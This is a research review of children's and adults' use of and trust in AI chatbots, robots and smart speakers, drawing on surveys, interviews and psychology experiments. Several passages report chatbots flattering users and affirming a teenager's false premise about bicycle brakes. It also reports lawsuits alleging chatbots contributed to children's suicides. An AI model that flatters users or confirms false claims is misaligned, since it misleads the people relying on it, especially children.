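Judging a system by its purpose can also mislead children who did not build it and have to guess what it is for. A child who thinks a homework chatbot was made to be right has little reason to check it. If the same child thinks a companion chatbot was made to cheer people up, the child may take flattery as a sign that the chatbot works well. According to a teacher, one of the youngest children in the study judged a chatbot by its character instead of its purpose, and would not trust it because the story character it was based on had eaten everybody's picnic.

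The chatbots also worked less well than some of their makers thought. Ozturk and colleagues had a language model compare 1,568 messages from 61 chatbots with the children's designs, after checking its ratings against human ones on earlier data. Only 45% of the messages adequately served the chatbot's stated purpose. The middle-schoolers' hobby chatbots matched their designs worst, scoring 2.56 out of 4 overall. Pride may have led some children to overrate their chatbots, since Xiao and colleagues cite research in which young children valued things they had made more than equivalent things made by others.

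### After the workshop

Children in these workshops did sums, repeated questions and compared explanations with answers, but it is unknown whether they kept doing so afterwards. After the LUMI programmes, the two older groups agreed more strongly that they could recognize made-up answers, but the survey did not test whether they could. Dangol and colleagues did not examine whether the puzzle players applied anything they had learned to other uses of AI, and Solyst and colleagues saw each group for a single session.

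It is also unclear what children do when no adult prompts them to question AI. The guessing game required the girls to judge whether each answer was correct. The adults at the summer camp asked whether AI could manage the puzzles, and the LUMI lessons included looking for errors. Dangol and colleagues recount a different situation, which a teacher described to the *New York Times*. Eighth-graders researching prophets for a lesson on the novel *Persepolis* found an AI-generated search result crediting Moses with getting chocolate stains out of T-shirts, and they copied it down. This is one teacher's anecdote, but the pupils were about as old as the girls who had learned to doubt ChatGPT's arithmetic. They probably knew enough to reject the claim if somebody had asked them whether it was true.

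## How children use and judge these systems outside the laboratory: surveys and interviews at scale

The eighth-graders who copied down the claim about Moses were doing an ordinary search, and nobody had asked them whether the result was true. Surveys are the main source of evidence about such everyday use. They reach far more children than workshops do, but they record only what children say they do.

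### How many children use AI, and for what

The largest study, EU Kids Online (2026), comes from a research network that has followed European children's internet use since 2006. The network surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries between April and November 2025. It found that 72% had used generative AI in the past month, from 45% of nine- and ten-year-olds to 86% of those aged 15 and 16. National figures ranged from 40% in Ireland to 100% in the Czech Republic, in every age group. The Czech figure is hard to believe and probably reflects how the question was asked or the answers were counted, but leaving it out would lower the average by only a point or two.

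Schoolwork was the most common use. In the previous month, 35% of the children had asked AI to summarise or explain a longer text, and 33% had used it to write essays or stories for school. A quarter had asked it what to do, watch or buy, and 16% had used it to make images or videos. Fifteen percent had talked to AI about their worries and got advice, and the same share had asked it about health or fitness.

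More recent British figures are higher. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, published in November 2026 by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported that children were ahead of adults, two-thirds of whom use chatbots. According to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the Irish online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. Among the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reported that 35% of the children who used chatbots did so every day.

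Yet in May, Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) had put the share of 8- to 17-year-olds who use AI at only 56%, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Every child who uses a chatbot uses AI, so this figure should have been at least as high as the one for chatbots. Use may have grown between the surveys, but some children probably also forget to count the chatbot in Snapchat or the summary above their search results when asked about "AI."

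### Using AI to avoid comparing sources

EU Kids Online asked users in six countries why they had used AI. The most common reason was to save time (43%). 12% ticked "because I trust Gen AI more than other sources," but the other 88% did not necessarily doubt it, since a child who trusts ChatGPT as much as a textbook would also have left the box empty. The figure varied from 2% in Croatia to 23% in Switzerland, but Croatian children ticked almost every reason less often than children elsewhere, so the gap may have little to do with trust.

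We learn more about belief from the network's interviews with 244 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 15 countries, all of whom used generative AI at least occasionally. Most considered it reliable. One 17-year-old in Austria said ChatGPT "always provides correct answers." A 17-year-old in Latvia preferred AI to Wikipedia because it "tries to verify the information." Giulia, a 16-year-old in Italy, thought that a person might stop at the first or second link but that ChatGPT analyses them all.

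These teenagers seem to think of a chatbot as a researcher who has already compared the sources. This goes further than believing that a chatbot stores facts, because it also gives them a reason not to check the answer. The belief is sometimes partly right, since a chatbot that searches the web may read several pages before it answers. But an answer written without searching may look much the same, even though the chatbot hasn't compared any sources.

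The interviews also support the idea that children carry their trust in Google over to chatbots. Many of the teenagers described AI as an improved search engine. "It's basically my new Google now," said Serena, aged 17. They liked not having to compare websites themselves. Maya, a 17-year-old in Austria, used ChatGPT for a presentation to avoid visiting five sites and comparing the information. But she would have needed that same comparison to check the answer, and it would have taken the time she was using ChatGPT to save. Among the survey's users, 34% had turned to AI because they could not find what they needed elsewhere, and some of them may have had nothing to compare the answer with.

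In Britain, Ofcom's May report found that few children questioned the accuracy of AI and that many did not appear to distinguish between different AI tools, according to DIGIT. In the United States, about one in five teenagers aged 13 to 17 got news from chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2026 and reported in Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026). A chatbot's errors about the news are hard to catch, because people who already know what happened have less reason to ask.

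### Doubt after a mistake

The teenagers who did check usually began after they had noticed the system make an error. Sam, a 14-year-old in Britain, said he always double-checked after a wrong answer in maths, but that without this experience "it's very easy to trust it." Giulia, who thought ChatGPT read every link, also said she always checked. ChatGPT had reasoned correctly through one of her maths exercises but got the calculation wrong, and it repeated the mistake when she objected.

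These teenagers learned to doubt chatbots by seeing them get maths wrong. Chatbots now make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so children who start using them today will have fewer chances to learn this way. Other errors are harder to notice. Francesco, a 17-year-old in Italy, asked ChatGPT why the front brake is on the right, although he knew that it is on the left. ChatGPT explained that most people are right-handed. He found its manner "super convincing" and noted that it rarely contradicts its users. Someone who really believed that the front brake was on the right would have come away more certain of it.

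Some of the teenagers who said that AI makes mistakes also said that they checked it, but others responded to their doubts differently. Michael, a 15-year-old in Austria, decided after one wrong answer to do his maths alone or ask somebody else. Maya did not trust ChatGPT at all for calculations in measurement technology, but was glad to let it compare websites. Sam had ChatGPT plan a day trip to Toulouse and sent the plan to his mother to organise, but did not mention checking it himself. The teenagers' doubt seems to be limited to the subject in which the error occurred. This may help explain why most of the children in Uppsala said that the AI could make mistakes but still preferred to ask it for facts.

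Some children also considered language when judging whether to rely on AI. Many had noticed that it made more errors in their national language, and switched to English for a better answer. One 17-year-old in Estonia started in Estonian and asked again in English if the first answer was not what he had expected. These children had learned to place their trust better without being taught, but only children who know enough English can do this.

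How often children check what AI tells them is still unknown. The survey questions in EU Kids Online's report did not cover checking, so nobody can compare the share of children who doubt AI with the share who check it. The interviews cannot reliably show how often children check either, because a teenager talking to a researcher about AI has an obvious reason to claim to always do it.

### Staying away

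Few children avoid AI altogether because they distrust it. EU Kids Online asked 1,438 children in five countries who had not used AI in the past month why they hadn't. The most common reasons were that they were not interested (45%) or had not needed it (43%). Only 13% said that it provides made-up or false information, slightly fewer than the 15% who thought that using it was like cheating or stealing other people's work. The share of children who had not used AI ranged from 11% in Italy to 41% in Norway, so only about 4% of all children in the five countries stayed away at least partly because of false information.

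In Italy, 18% of children who didn't use AI were afraid of interacting with it, the highest share of any country surveyed. But nearly nine in ten Italian children used AI, so these fearful non-users were only about 2% of the country's children.

Distrust was much more prominent in the interviews, where it was one of the main reasons for limiting use, especially among older teenagers. This is probably because the interviewees all used AI and had seen it go wrong. Children who trust AI too little may therefore mostly be users like Michael, who give up on it for one subject. A survey that only counts users and non-users would miss them, and their judgment may be out of date once the system improves.

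### Confiding in something that is not alive

Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper published with the November figures, is about AI companions, which are chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Children also use general assistants such as ChatGPT in this way. For *Talking to machines* (2026), Herbert, Lister and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 on behalf of the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. Only 8% had ever used a companion, while 78% had used a general assistant, half of them for personal or social reasons.

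Estimates of how many children rely on AI emotionally depend heavily on the question asked. The table adds figures from a British study, Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), and from a second article on Ofcom's research, Children of the Digital Age's *Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (2026).

| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the Digital Age, on Ofcom | UK chatbot users, 8–17 | Using a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | 9% |
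| EU Kids Online | All children, 9–16 | Talking to AI about worries and getting advice, past month | 15% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australian users, 10–17 | Ever chatting with AI about feelings or challenges | 22% |
| Internet Matters | UK child users | Finding that a chatbot feels like talking to a friend | 35% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australian users, 10–17 | Any personal or social use, including health advice | 54% |
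| Children of the Digital Age, on Ofcom | UK chatbot users, 8–17 | Feeling supported by the chatbot | 69% |

A news report could cite either 9% or 69% from the same Ofcom survey. The lower figure leaves out children who ask a chatbot about a quarrel but would not call it company, while the higher one may include children who felt supported with schoolwork such as fractions.

The Australian figures show that most children who use AI for personal reasons also use it for factual ones. Among users, 91% had used AI to find information, learn or translate, and 54% had used it for personal or social reasons. At least 45% must therefore have done both, which is more than four-fifths of the personal users. Children who use AI for both purposes do not necessarily believe it equally about both. Nicola, a 15-year-old in Italy, asked ChatGPT to keep him company when he couldn't sleep, but said of medical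 advice, "I'd trust the doctor more."

Children can confide in a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. Marika, a 16-year-old in Poland, found it easier to tell her problems to "something that's not alive rather than to a real person." An Italian girl pointed out that a chatbot "can't throw it back in your face." Both had a reason to talk to it because it was a machine, so reminding them of that would be unlikely to put them off. If they made a mistake, it was to assume that a chatbot keeps no record of what they say because it can't gossip. A British 14-year-old was more careful: "It's a computer, like all the data is stored."

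Other young users do see something like a mind or goodwill in chatbots. McStay and Bakir (2026) surveyed 1,009 British teenagers aged 13 to 18 for *Do AI Companions Understand?*, and most said that AI companions do understand. All of them used AI companions, however, so they may be more inclined than other teenagers to think so, and "understand" could mean following a sentence or sharing a feeling. Children of the Digital Age also describes a study of German primary pupils by Antonia Rosada and Nicole Krämer, in which most children believed that a chatbot genuinely wanted to help them. They were less confident that it could keep a secret, whereas Marika valued a chatbot's discretion.

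Mistakes about personal matters can be serious. Kathy, a 17-year-old in Malta, asked a chatbot about chest pain and was content when it told her she would be fine. Families in the United States have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots contributed to their children's suicides. These allegations show the harm that may result when a distressed child relies on a chatbot, but not how many children trust chatbots too much.

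### Wrong answers, age and experience

None of these surveys recorded whether the answers children believed were correct. A Swiss child who trusts AI more than other sources may be comparing it with a well-edited encyclopedia or with rumours on TikTok, and the preference is likely to mislead the child only in the first case. Questions about bad experiences do not solve this problem. In the Australian survey, 6% of users said AI had given them harmful advice, but this figure leaves out the clearest cases of over-trust, in which children believed harmful advice and never discovered that it was harmful.

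The surveys also cannot separate the effects of age from those of experience. Older children have used AI more and ask it different things. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *From homework to heartache*, younger Australians were more likely to use AI for entertainment, curiosity and chatting, while teenagers increasingly asked for advice about their lives and health. If a 15-year-old doubts AI more than a 10-year-old does, it may be because the 15-year-old is more mature, has seen more wrong answers or asks harder questions.

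In EU Kids Online's six countries, the share of users who said they trusted AI more than other sources hardly changed with age. It was 13% at nine and ten, 8% at 11 and 12, 10% at 13 and 14, and 13% at 15 and 16. Age may make no difference, or growing familiarity may raise trust while better judgment lowers it by about as much. The youngest users may also be unusually keen on AI, because fewer than half of children their age use it at all. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same children for several years, or compare children of the same age who had used AI for different lengths of time. Either study would need to test the children on answers known to be right or wrong.

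## Where adults and children differ, and how far one predicts the other

Most chatbot users are adults, so it matters whether children's mistakes predict theirs. They may, according to one argument, because people keep their first ideas about how things work even after schooling and experience teach them better ones, and they return to the old ideas when hurried or distracted. If so, a six-year-old's beliefs about chatbots would show what an adult falls back on under those conditions.

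Experiments on biology and physics support the argument well. Researchers have hardly tested it on machines, and when they gave children and adults the same task, the two groups mostly behaved differently.

### First ideas that survive schooling

Young children readily explain nature by its purpose, accepting, for example, that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink. Educated adults normally reject such explanations, but the psychologists Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset found in 2009 that undergraduates tended to accept them when they had to answer fast. Professional physical scientists showed the same tendency under time pressure, according to Newswise's *Even Professional Scientists Are Compelled to See Purpose in Nature*. Adults with Alzheimer's disease also accept these explanations, while other adults of the same age do not.

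*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) tested whether childhood ideas about school science persist in adults. The study gave 65 undergraduates 200 statements from ten fields, including astronomy, germs and fractions, and asked them to judge each one true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Children's theories and science agree on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth," and disagree on the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun." Averaged over the ten fields, the students judged 84% of the statements correctly when the two agreed and 63% when they disagreed. They were also slower in every field when the two disagreed, by up to 0.6 seconds, though in two fields the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

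The delay is better evidence than a wrong answer, which might only mean that the student never learned the science, because the delay remained in most fields when the researchers counted only correct answers. Disputed statements might still be harder for some other reason, such as being less familiar, but that would not explain an earlier experiment that Shtulman and Valcarcel describe. In it, biology professors at Yale, who certainly knew that plants are alive, were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals.

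Early intuitions also seem to persist as people age. Shtulman later compared 104 adults who were about 20 on average with 48 who were about 65, and concluded that these intuitions last more than four decades after people learn the science.

These results are only weak evidence about chatbots. Today's adults grew up without chatbots, so they have no childhood theory of them. They might still hold a more general childhood expectation, such as that anything that answers in whole sentences has a mind. Many adults also have no better theory to override it. Almost everyone learns at school that the Earth goes round the sun, but few people have been taught how a language model picks its next word. An adult who thinks that ChatGPT looks up its answers may be using the only theory he has ever had, so more time to think wouldn't help him.

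A slow correct answer is also still correct. An old idea leads to misplaced trust only if it changes which answers people accept.

### Quick judgments about robots

The closest test with a machine is in Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*. Adults saw pictures of a humanoid robot called iCub and chose which of two descriptions better fitted what it was doing. One description was mental, such as "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball," and the other was mechanical, such as "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements."

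In the first experiment, 79 people read one description, then the other, and decided whether to switch. They switched about 0.37 seconds faster from a mechanical description to a mental one than the other way round. In the second experiment, 72 people made the choice while remembering a pattern of black and white squares. Mental descriptions had a bigger speed advantage when the pattern was complex and so took more attention to remember.

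The persistence argument predicts this result, but the difference is in speed, and the first experiment found no corresponding difference in how often people chose each option. People may also read mental descriptions faster simply because they usually talk that way about anything that moves. No children took part, so the result doesn't link the adults' quick response to a belief they once held.

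Other experiments suggest the opposite. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which adults predicted how a person, a computer and a robot would behave. Those who answered quickly distinguished more sharply between people and machines than those who answered slowly. In another of these studies, participants attributed more human-like goals to a robot only after the researchers asked them to watch its choices closely.

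Baker and colleagues then showed adults a short video of a robot whose behaviour was ambiguous. Participants who reported more mental conflict while answering attributed more of a mind to the robot. In an earlier experiment, where people worked with a robot that plainly could not perceive its surroundings, those with more conflict saw fewer intentions in computers. Further thought can therefore lead adults to see either more or less of a mind in a machine, depending on what it does. Some adults start by thinking "it's a machine" and attribute more of a mind to it as they reason, so hurrying them would make them attribute less.

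*The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper from 2026, extends the argument to language models. It cites research in which users ascribed beliefs and goals to systems that they acknowledged had none. This suggests that knowing better is not enough to prevent the habit, but not that the habit began in childhood, since an adult could pick it up from a program that writes like a person.

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries and chat transcripts from 24 adults who used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week, and interviewed them. Many had quite sophisticated ideas of what the system was, but the researchers concluded that its personalised, positive and persuasive language seemed to discourage users from remembering that they were talking to a machine. The study selected frequent users, so it probably missed people who are put off by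 such language.

### Two speakers and a favourite song

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether a child understands that people can believe something untrue. In the classic version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the ball to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

*Theory of AI Mind* (Dietz, Outa and colleagues, 2023) adapted the task to smart speakers. In a video, a man called Scotty talks to two characters named Paisia, one in his office and one in the dining room. For some participants the two Paisias were women, and for others they were Google Home speakers with the same voice. Scotty tells the Paisia in the office that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus." He then goes to the dining room and tells the other Paisia that it is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider." Back in the office, he asks the first Paisia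 to play his favourite song.

The 57 adults mostly answered that the woman in the office should play the first song, because she cannot know what Scotty said in the dining room, and that the connected speaker in the office should play the second, because two connected speakers can draw on the same stored information. The 131 children, aged three to eight, did not clearly distinguish the speakers from the women. By the age of five, they expected each speaker to go by what that speaker had heard. Answers began to differ by whether the family owned connected speakers only among the oldest children, and that trend was too weak to rely on.

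The children's theory of people was correct, but they mistakenly applied it to machines, which work differently. Those who did well on ordinary false-belief stories also tended to do well when the Paisias were women, with a correlation of 0.66.

This mistake could mislead a child who tries to check an answer. A child who thinks two smart speakers have separate minds has reason to treat their agreement as a second opinion. But if the speakers in the kitchen and the bedroom both wrongly say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, both answers come from the same source.

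Adults avoid this error with speakers because of their theory, but the theory does not fit every chatbot. Some chatbots save information about the user, so what someone types on a laptop may be available on their phone, while others start each conversation afresh. The experiment also did not show whether adults still hold the child's theory, because they could take their time.

### Going along with robots

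In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several others in the room, who were working for him, had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them about a third of the time, although the right answer was easy to see.

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with three small humanoid robots. Sixty adults judged the lines: 20 alone, 20 after three people had answered, and 20 after the three robots had answered. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the people or robots all gave the same wrong answer. On these rounds, adults who answered after people did much worse than those who answered alone, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's. Adults who answered after the robots did about as well as those who answered alone.

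The researchers also tested 43 children aged seven to nine, who judged the lines either alone or after the robots had answered. The children did worse with the robots, but only on the rounds where the robots were wrong, so the excitement of meeting robots doesn't explain the drop. On those rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'.

The 74% is the share of the children's mistakes that matched the robots' answers, not the share of children who gave in. It doesn't show how many mistakes the children made. With three lines to choose from, a child who picked a wrong line at random would match the robots about half the time.

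A researcher who had tested only the children would have wrongly predicted that adults yield to these robots too. It is less clear why the groups differed. No children judged the lines after hearing other people's answers, so children may give in more to any group. The adults had also read that the study was about vision in humans and robots, which may have made them wonder how well the robots could see. The children heard only that it was an "eye test." The robots were also 58 centimetres tall, which may have made them more convincing companions for a child than for an adult.

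The children could see the lines, so some of them may have repeated an answer they did not believe, which would show social pressure more than trust. A chatbot on a phone does not sit at the table and look at the child, as these robots sometimes did, and people usually ask it questions whose answers they can't already see.

### Unease about location tracking

Adults and children also disagree about what other people might do with a device. In a series of studies described in their article for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, Girouard and Gelman taught adults and children aged 4 to 17 how location trackers work, then asked how acceptable it was to track someone else's belongings, such as a backpack.

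Until about the age of 11, children thought of tracking almost entirely as a way to find lost things and expressed no unease. Adults were consistently negative, mentioning theft and stalking or saying that tracking without permission was wrong. Children showed a similar lack of unease when the researchers asked about a stranger who looked at photos that someone had stored online. The stranger did the owner no good, so the children can't have been weighing a benefit against a risk. Some held the owner responsible: "Well if they put it there then they know."

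Girouard and Gelman conclude that young children are quite trusting of digital devices. This is trust in the goodwill of whoever is using the device, which is separate from trust in the accuracy of its answers and changes later. Many children prefer a device for facts at seven but don't begin to worry about tracking until eleven, so there is no single age at which children start to think about technology as adults do.

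Adults who dislike trackers may still be relaxed about chatbots. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 adults went through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, then drew where they thought their data went. ChatGPT passed the request to another company's booking service, while Gemini used one of Google's own. The participants trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more and worried about it less, although people generally trust a company's own services more than those of outsiders. This was apparently because they had a simpler picture of where their data went with ChatGPT, which is not evidence that the data was safe.

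### How adults explain chatbots

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) studied folk theories of chatbots through focus groups with laypeople. Participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how the chatbot works, what it is like and what users should expect from it. They formed these theories by trying chatbots, comparing them with familiar objects and interpreting terms such as "machine learning." The theories influenced how they used chatbots.

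Children learn by trial and comparison too. In Dangol and colleagues' puzzle game, ten-year-old Finn decided that the AI was learning because its second attempt was better than its first. Adults probably reason from technical terms more often than children do, because they have heard more of them, and this can lead to the same mistake. Someone who takes "machine learning" literally may expect a chatbot never to repeat an error once it has accepted a correction.

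Adults also resemble the European teenagers who began checking ChatGPT's answers after it got their maths wrong. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that users became more cautious after encountering deceptive information, but came to trust the technology more when they saw advantages in using it. This caution may therefore fade as a system becomes more useful, even if it is no more accurate on the subject where it failed.

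The belief that machines take no sides may be largely confined to adults. Communication researchers call it the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people. It differs from young children's belief that a chatbot wants to help them, because an impartial adviser favours nobody. Adults who have dealt with salespeople and partisan newspapers have reason to value a source with no interests of its own, and may then accept a slanted product recommendation from a machine. Children may hold this belief too, since interviewers have mostly asked them whether a machine thinks, feels or means well, and seldom whether it is fair. Giulia, the Italian 16-year-old who thought that ChatGPT analyses every link, believed something similar.

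In *Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities*, Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues (2026) analysed posts from three Reddit forums about AI companions and found that adults anthropomorphized chatbots more than teenagers did. People who post about their AI companions are hardly typical of their age groups, and adults may also write about relationships more elaborately. Still, this finding and the readiness of some adults to see an alien mind behind Stable Diffusion's pictures make it hard to argue that anthropomorphism declines steadily from childhood on.

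### Intelligence, feeling and advice

On factual questions, older children and adults both seem to base their trust in an AI on how intelligent they think it is. In Colombatto and colleagues' quiz about populations, adults rated ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for the capacity to experience things such as happiness or fear. About 43% ruled out consciousness. Among people who saw almost no feeling in ChatGPT, those who rated its intelligence 10 points higher took about three percentage points more of its advice. People who saw more feeling in it took slightly less.

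The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional AI as more volatile or biased, and so as a worse source of facts. Warmth also has little relevance in a quiz about populations, whereas it raised trust in the conversations that Kadambi and colleagues studied.

Participants did not become warier as the quiz went on, although more than a third of the advice was wrong. They followed 57% of the conflicting advice in the first half and 60% in the second. They got feedback on their answers only occasionally, if at all, so they had little chance to notice the errors.

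Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi found a similar result with their Mind and Heart robots, but only in children of about seven and a half and older. A researcher could therefore have predicted the adults' behaviour from the older children but not from the younger ones. This fits poorly with the persistence argument, according to which the earliest ideas are the best guide to adults.

### Shared, fading and adult beliefs

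The table sorts the main beliefs by age. Few rows are based on a single study that included both children and adults, so some of the differences may arise because the studies used different questions or machines.

| Belief | Children | Adults | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that seems clever is worth believing about facts | From about seven | Yes | Shared with older children |
| A visible mistake is a reason for caution | Yes, at least among teenagers | Yes | Shared |
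| A talking machine has feelings | Some, more often when young | Few for ChatGPT, more among users of companions | Fades unevenly |
| Two connected speakers know only what each has heard | Ages five to eight | Mostly not | Fades after eight |
| Robots that all agree are worth going along with | Ages seven to nine | Not with small robots | Probably fades |
| Tracking other people's belongings is harmless | Until about 11 | No | Fades |
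| An image generator has a point of view of its own | Rarely | Some | Mostly adults |
| A machine takes no sides | Seldom asked | Some | Possibly adults only |

### Why the ages differ

Development explains part of what Dietz and colleagues found. Between the ages of three and five, children learn that people can hold false beliefs, and their answers about the two women changed accordingly. An eight-year-old already understands false beliefs, but to answer correctly about the speakers, he also needs to know that connected devices can share information, a fact somebody could tell him.

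People might learn that fact from experience, although owning the devices seems to do little by itself. Adults with two or more smart speakers at home answered no differently from other adults. Adults may have learned about shared accounts from phones or at work. In Colombatto and colleagues' survey, people who often used social AI, such as the companion app Replika, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice. Frequent users of assistants such as Siri took more of its advice, a difference that researchers would miss if they asked only how much AI someone uses.

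Children say that natural objects such as rocks have a purpose, and Western-educated adults do not, but those adults are both older and better schooled. In *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, Casler and Kelemen (2008) studied Romani adults in Romania who had little schooling, to ask whether people drop such explanations because they grow up or because they study science. A similar study of chatbots would need adults who have never used one, and they are becoming hard to find in many countries.

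A third possibility is that the groups differ because they were born at different times. Unlike today's children, the adults in these studies learned what a computer was before computers could hold a conversation. A child who treats smart speakers as separate minds at eight may, at thirty, think differently from today's thirty-year-olds. The machines also change, so adults who resisted three toy-sized robots in 2018 might not resist a chatbot that gives reasons for its answers.

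In July 2023, 33% of the adults in one survey ruled out consciousness in ChatGPT, compared with 43% in Colombatto and colleagues' quiz 13 months later. The researchers attributed the increase to differences between the samples. A 10-point gap between children tested in one year and adults tested in another is therefore poor evidence of an effect of age.

Some apparent differences in belief may be differences in vocabulary. An adult can call tracking "an invasion of privacy," while a nine-year-old may feel uneasy but not have a phrase for it. Vocabulary is unlikely to explain the whole change, because participants also judged whether the tracking was acceptable. Vocabulary matters even less in the speaker task, where a child only has to name a song. It is a bigger problem when comparing children's interviews with adults' focus groups, because people with larger vocabularies will seem to have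 more theories.

### From a child's belief to an adult's mistake

Researchers who want to predict adults' behaviour from children's would need to give both groups the same task with the same system in the same year. They would also need to run the task with people in place of the machine, which Vollmer and colleagues did not do with children. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether participants' responses reflect a belief about machines or a general readiness to go along with others.

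Testing whether the child's theory persists in adults would require putting them under pressure, and Dietz and colleagues' task would suit this well. Suppose that unhurried adults are right 85% of the time about both the women and the speakers (these figures are invented). If a tight time limit lowered their accuracy to 70% on both, that would suggest they were guessing more. If accuracy stayed at 85% for the women but fell to 55% for the speakers, that would suggest they were falling back on the child's theory. A test that used only the speakers could not separate these two explanations.

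Neither result would show that adults trust the wrong answers. Showing that would require a task that gives adults both correct and incorrect advice, on both personal and factual subjects, with and without the time limit.

Until someone runs such experiments, children's beliefs are more useful for suggesting which adult mistakes to look for than for estimating how common they are. Children's beliefs about the two speakers suggest one such mistake. Adults seem to know that connected speakers can share what they have heard, but many users have no way of telling when two chatbots with different names and logos run on the same language model. An adult who would never treat the two speakers as independent sources might ask both chatbots about a medicine, get the same wrong answer twice, and feel reassured.

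## Telling users that the system is not a person: experiments on identity disclosure and style

Identity disclosure means telling users what a system is, for example that it is a program and has no feelings. New York and California now require it of companion chatbots, on the theory that people will become less attached to a companion if they remember that it is not human.

Researchers have tested whether disclosure changes what people think a system is, how close they feel to it and how much they say they trust it, but rarely whether it leads them to accept fewer wrong answers.

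### Fourteen interruptions

Most of the evidence from younger children concerns a robot. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), van Straten, Peter and colleagues had 144 Dutch schoolchildren aged eight and nine each spend about 12 minutes with Nao, the humanoid robot that Flanagan and colleagues also asked children about. Nao asked each child's name, age and favourite colour, acted out sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced.

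An experimenter sat beside each child and interrupted the conversation with Nao 14 times. With half the children, she added something about the topic, such as which creatures appear in fairy tales. With the others, she explained what Nao lacked. After Nao asked about favourite colours, for example, she said that "machines don't like or dislike anything." Nao's own lines were the same for every child, and the two sets of interruptions were almost the same length.

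She also demonstrated some of Nao's limits. She had the child answer "pizza" to a question for which Nao had replies only about fries and pancakes, and she turned Nao around so that it kept talking with its back to the child. The children therefore learned both what the robot was and what it could not do, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

Afterwards another researcher asked the children to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about Nao. The last column of the table gives the effect size, which here is the share of the variation in ratings that the explanations account for.

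| Rating of Nao | Without explanations | With explanations | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has mental abilities | 3.53 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| Is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 0.32 |
| Is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
| Feels like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 0.03 |
| Is a friend I feel close to | 3.89 | 3.75 | 0.01 |
| Can be trusted | 4.33 | 3.89 | 0.08 |

The explanations changed the children's beliefs about Nao's mind far more than their trust in it. The first row probably exaggerates the change in beliefs, because one of its statements was that Nao could think for itself. The experimenter had just denied this, so a child could disagree simply by remembering what she had said. Van Straten and colleagues anticipated this problem and also used a broader set of statements, such as that Nao is a kind of person. Agreement with those fell from 3.53 to 2.22. On a nine-point scale from human to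 machine, the average moved only from 5.03 to 6.00, so even after 14 explanations the children did not clearly see Nao as a machine.

The difference in closeness was small enough to be due to chance, but with 72 children in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 0.4 points, which would be nearly as large as the fall in trust.

Trust also varied much more among the children who heard the explanations. Some of them probably lost a good deal of trust while others lost hardly any, although ratings in the other group were so close to the maximum that they had little room to vary. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that trust may have fallen because the children believed less in the robot's goodwill, or because they felt that it had withheld what the experimenter told them.

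### The robot's own account, and the person at the controls

In the Amsterdam researchers' later experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), some of the 276 children aged eight to ten heard the robot itself explain that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children trusted it less than the others did and felt less close to it. The impression that Nao was hiding something therefore seems unlikely to fully explain why children lost trust in it. If it did, a robot that explained its own limits should have kept their trust.

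The children who heard the robot's account also anthropomorphized it less, which statistically explained part of the fall in both closeness and trust. Seeing the robot as less like themselves helped explain only the fall in closeness. These links are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned which children heard the account but could not assign how much each child anthropomorphized the robot.

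In the 2020 experiment, a research assistant in the room controlled Nao, but the experimenter told the children that "the computer inside it" determined what it did. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged seven to ten met a Nao robot whose operator worked either openly or in secret. Children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less autonomous and less human, but felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much. The researchers also varied whether the robot described itself. The self-description made children see the robot as less similar to themselves but did not affect closeness or trust.

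| Experiment | What the children learned | Who told or showed them | Anthropomorphism | Closeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Straten and colleagues, 144 children | Nao cannot think, feel or understand people | Experimenter | Lower | No reliable change | Lower |
| *The wizard and I*, 168 children | A person controls the robot | Operator working openly | Lower | No reliable change | No reliable change |
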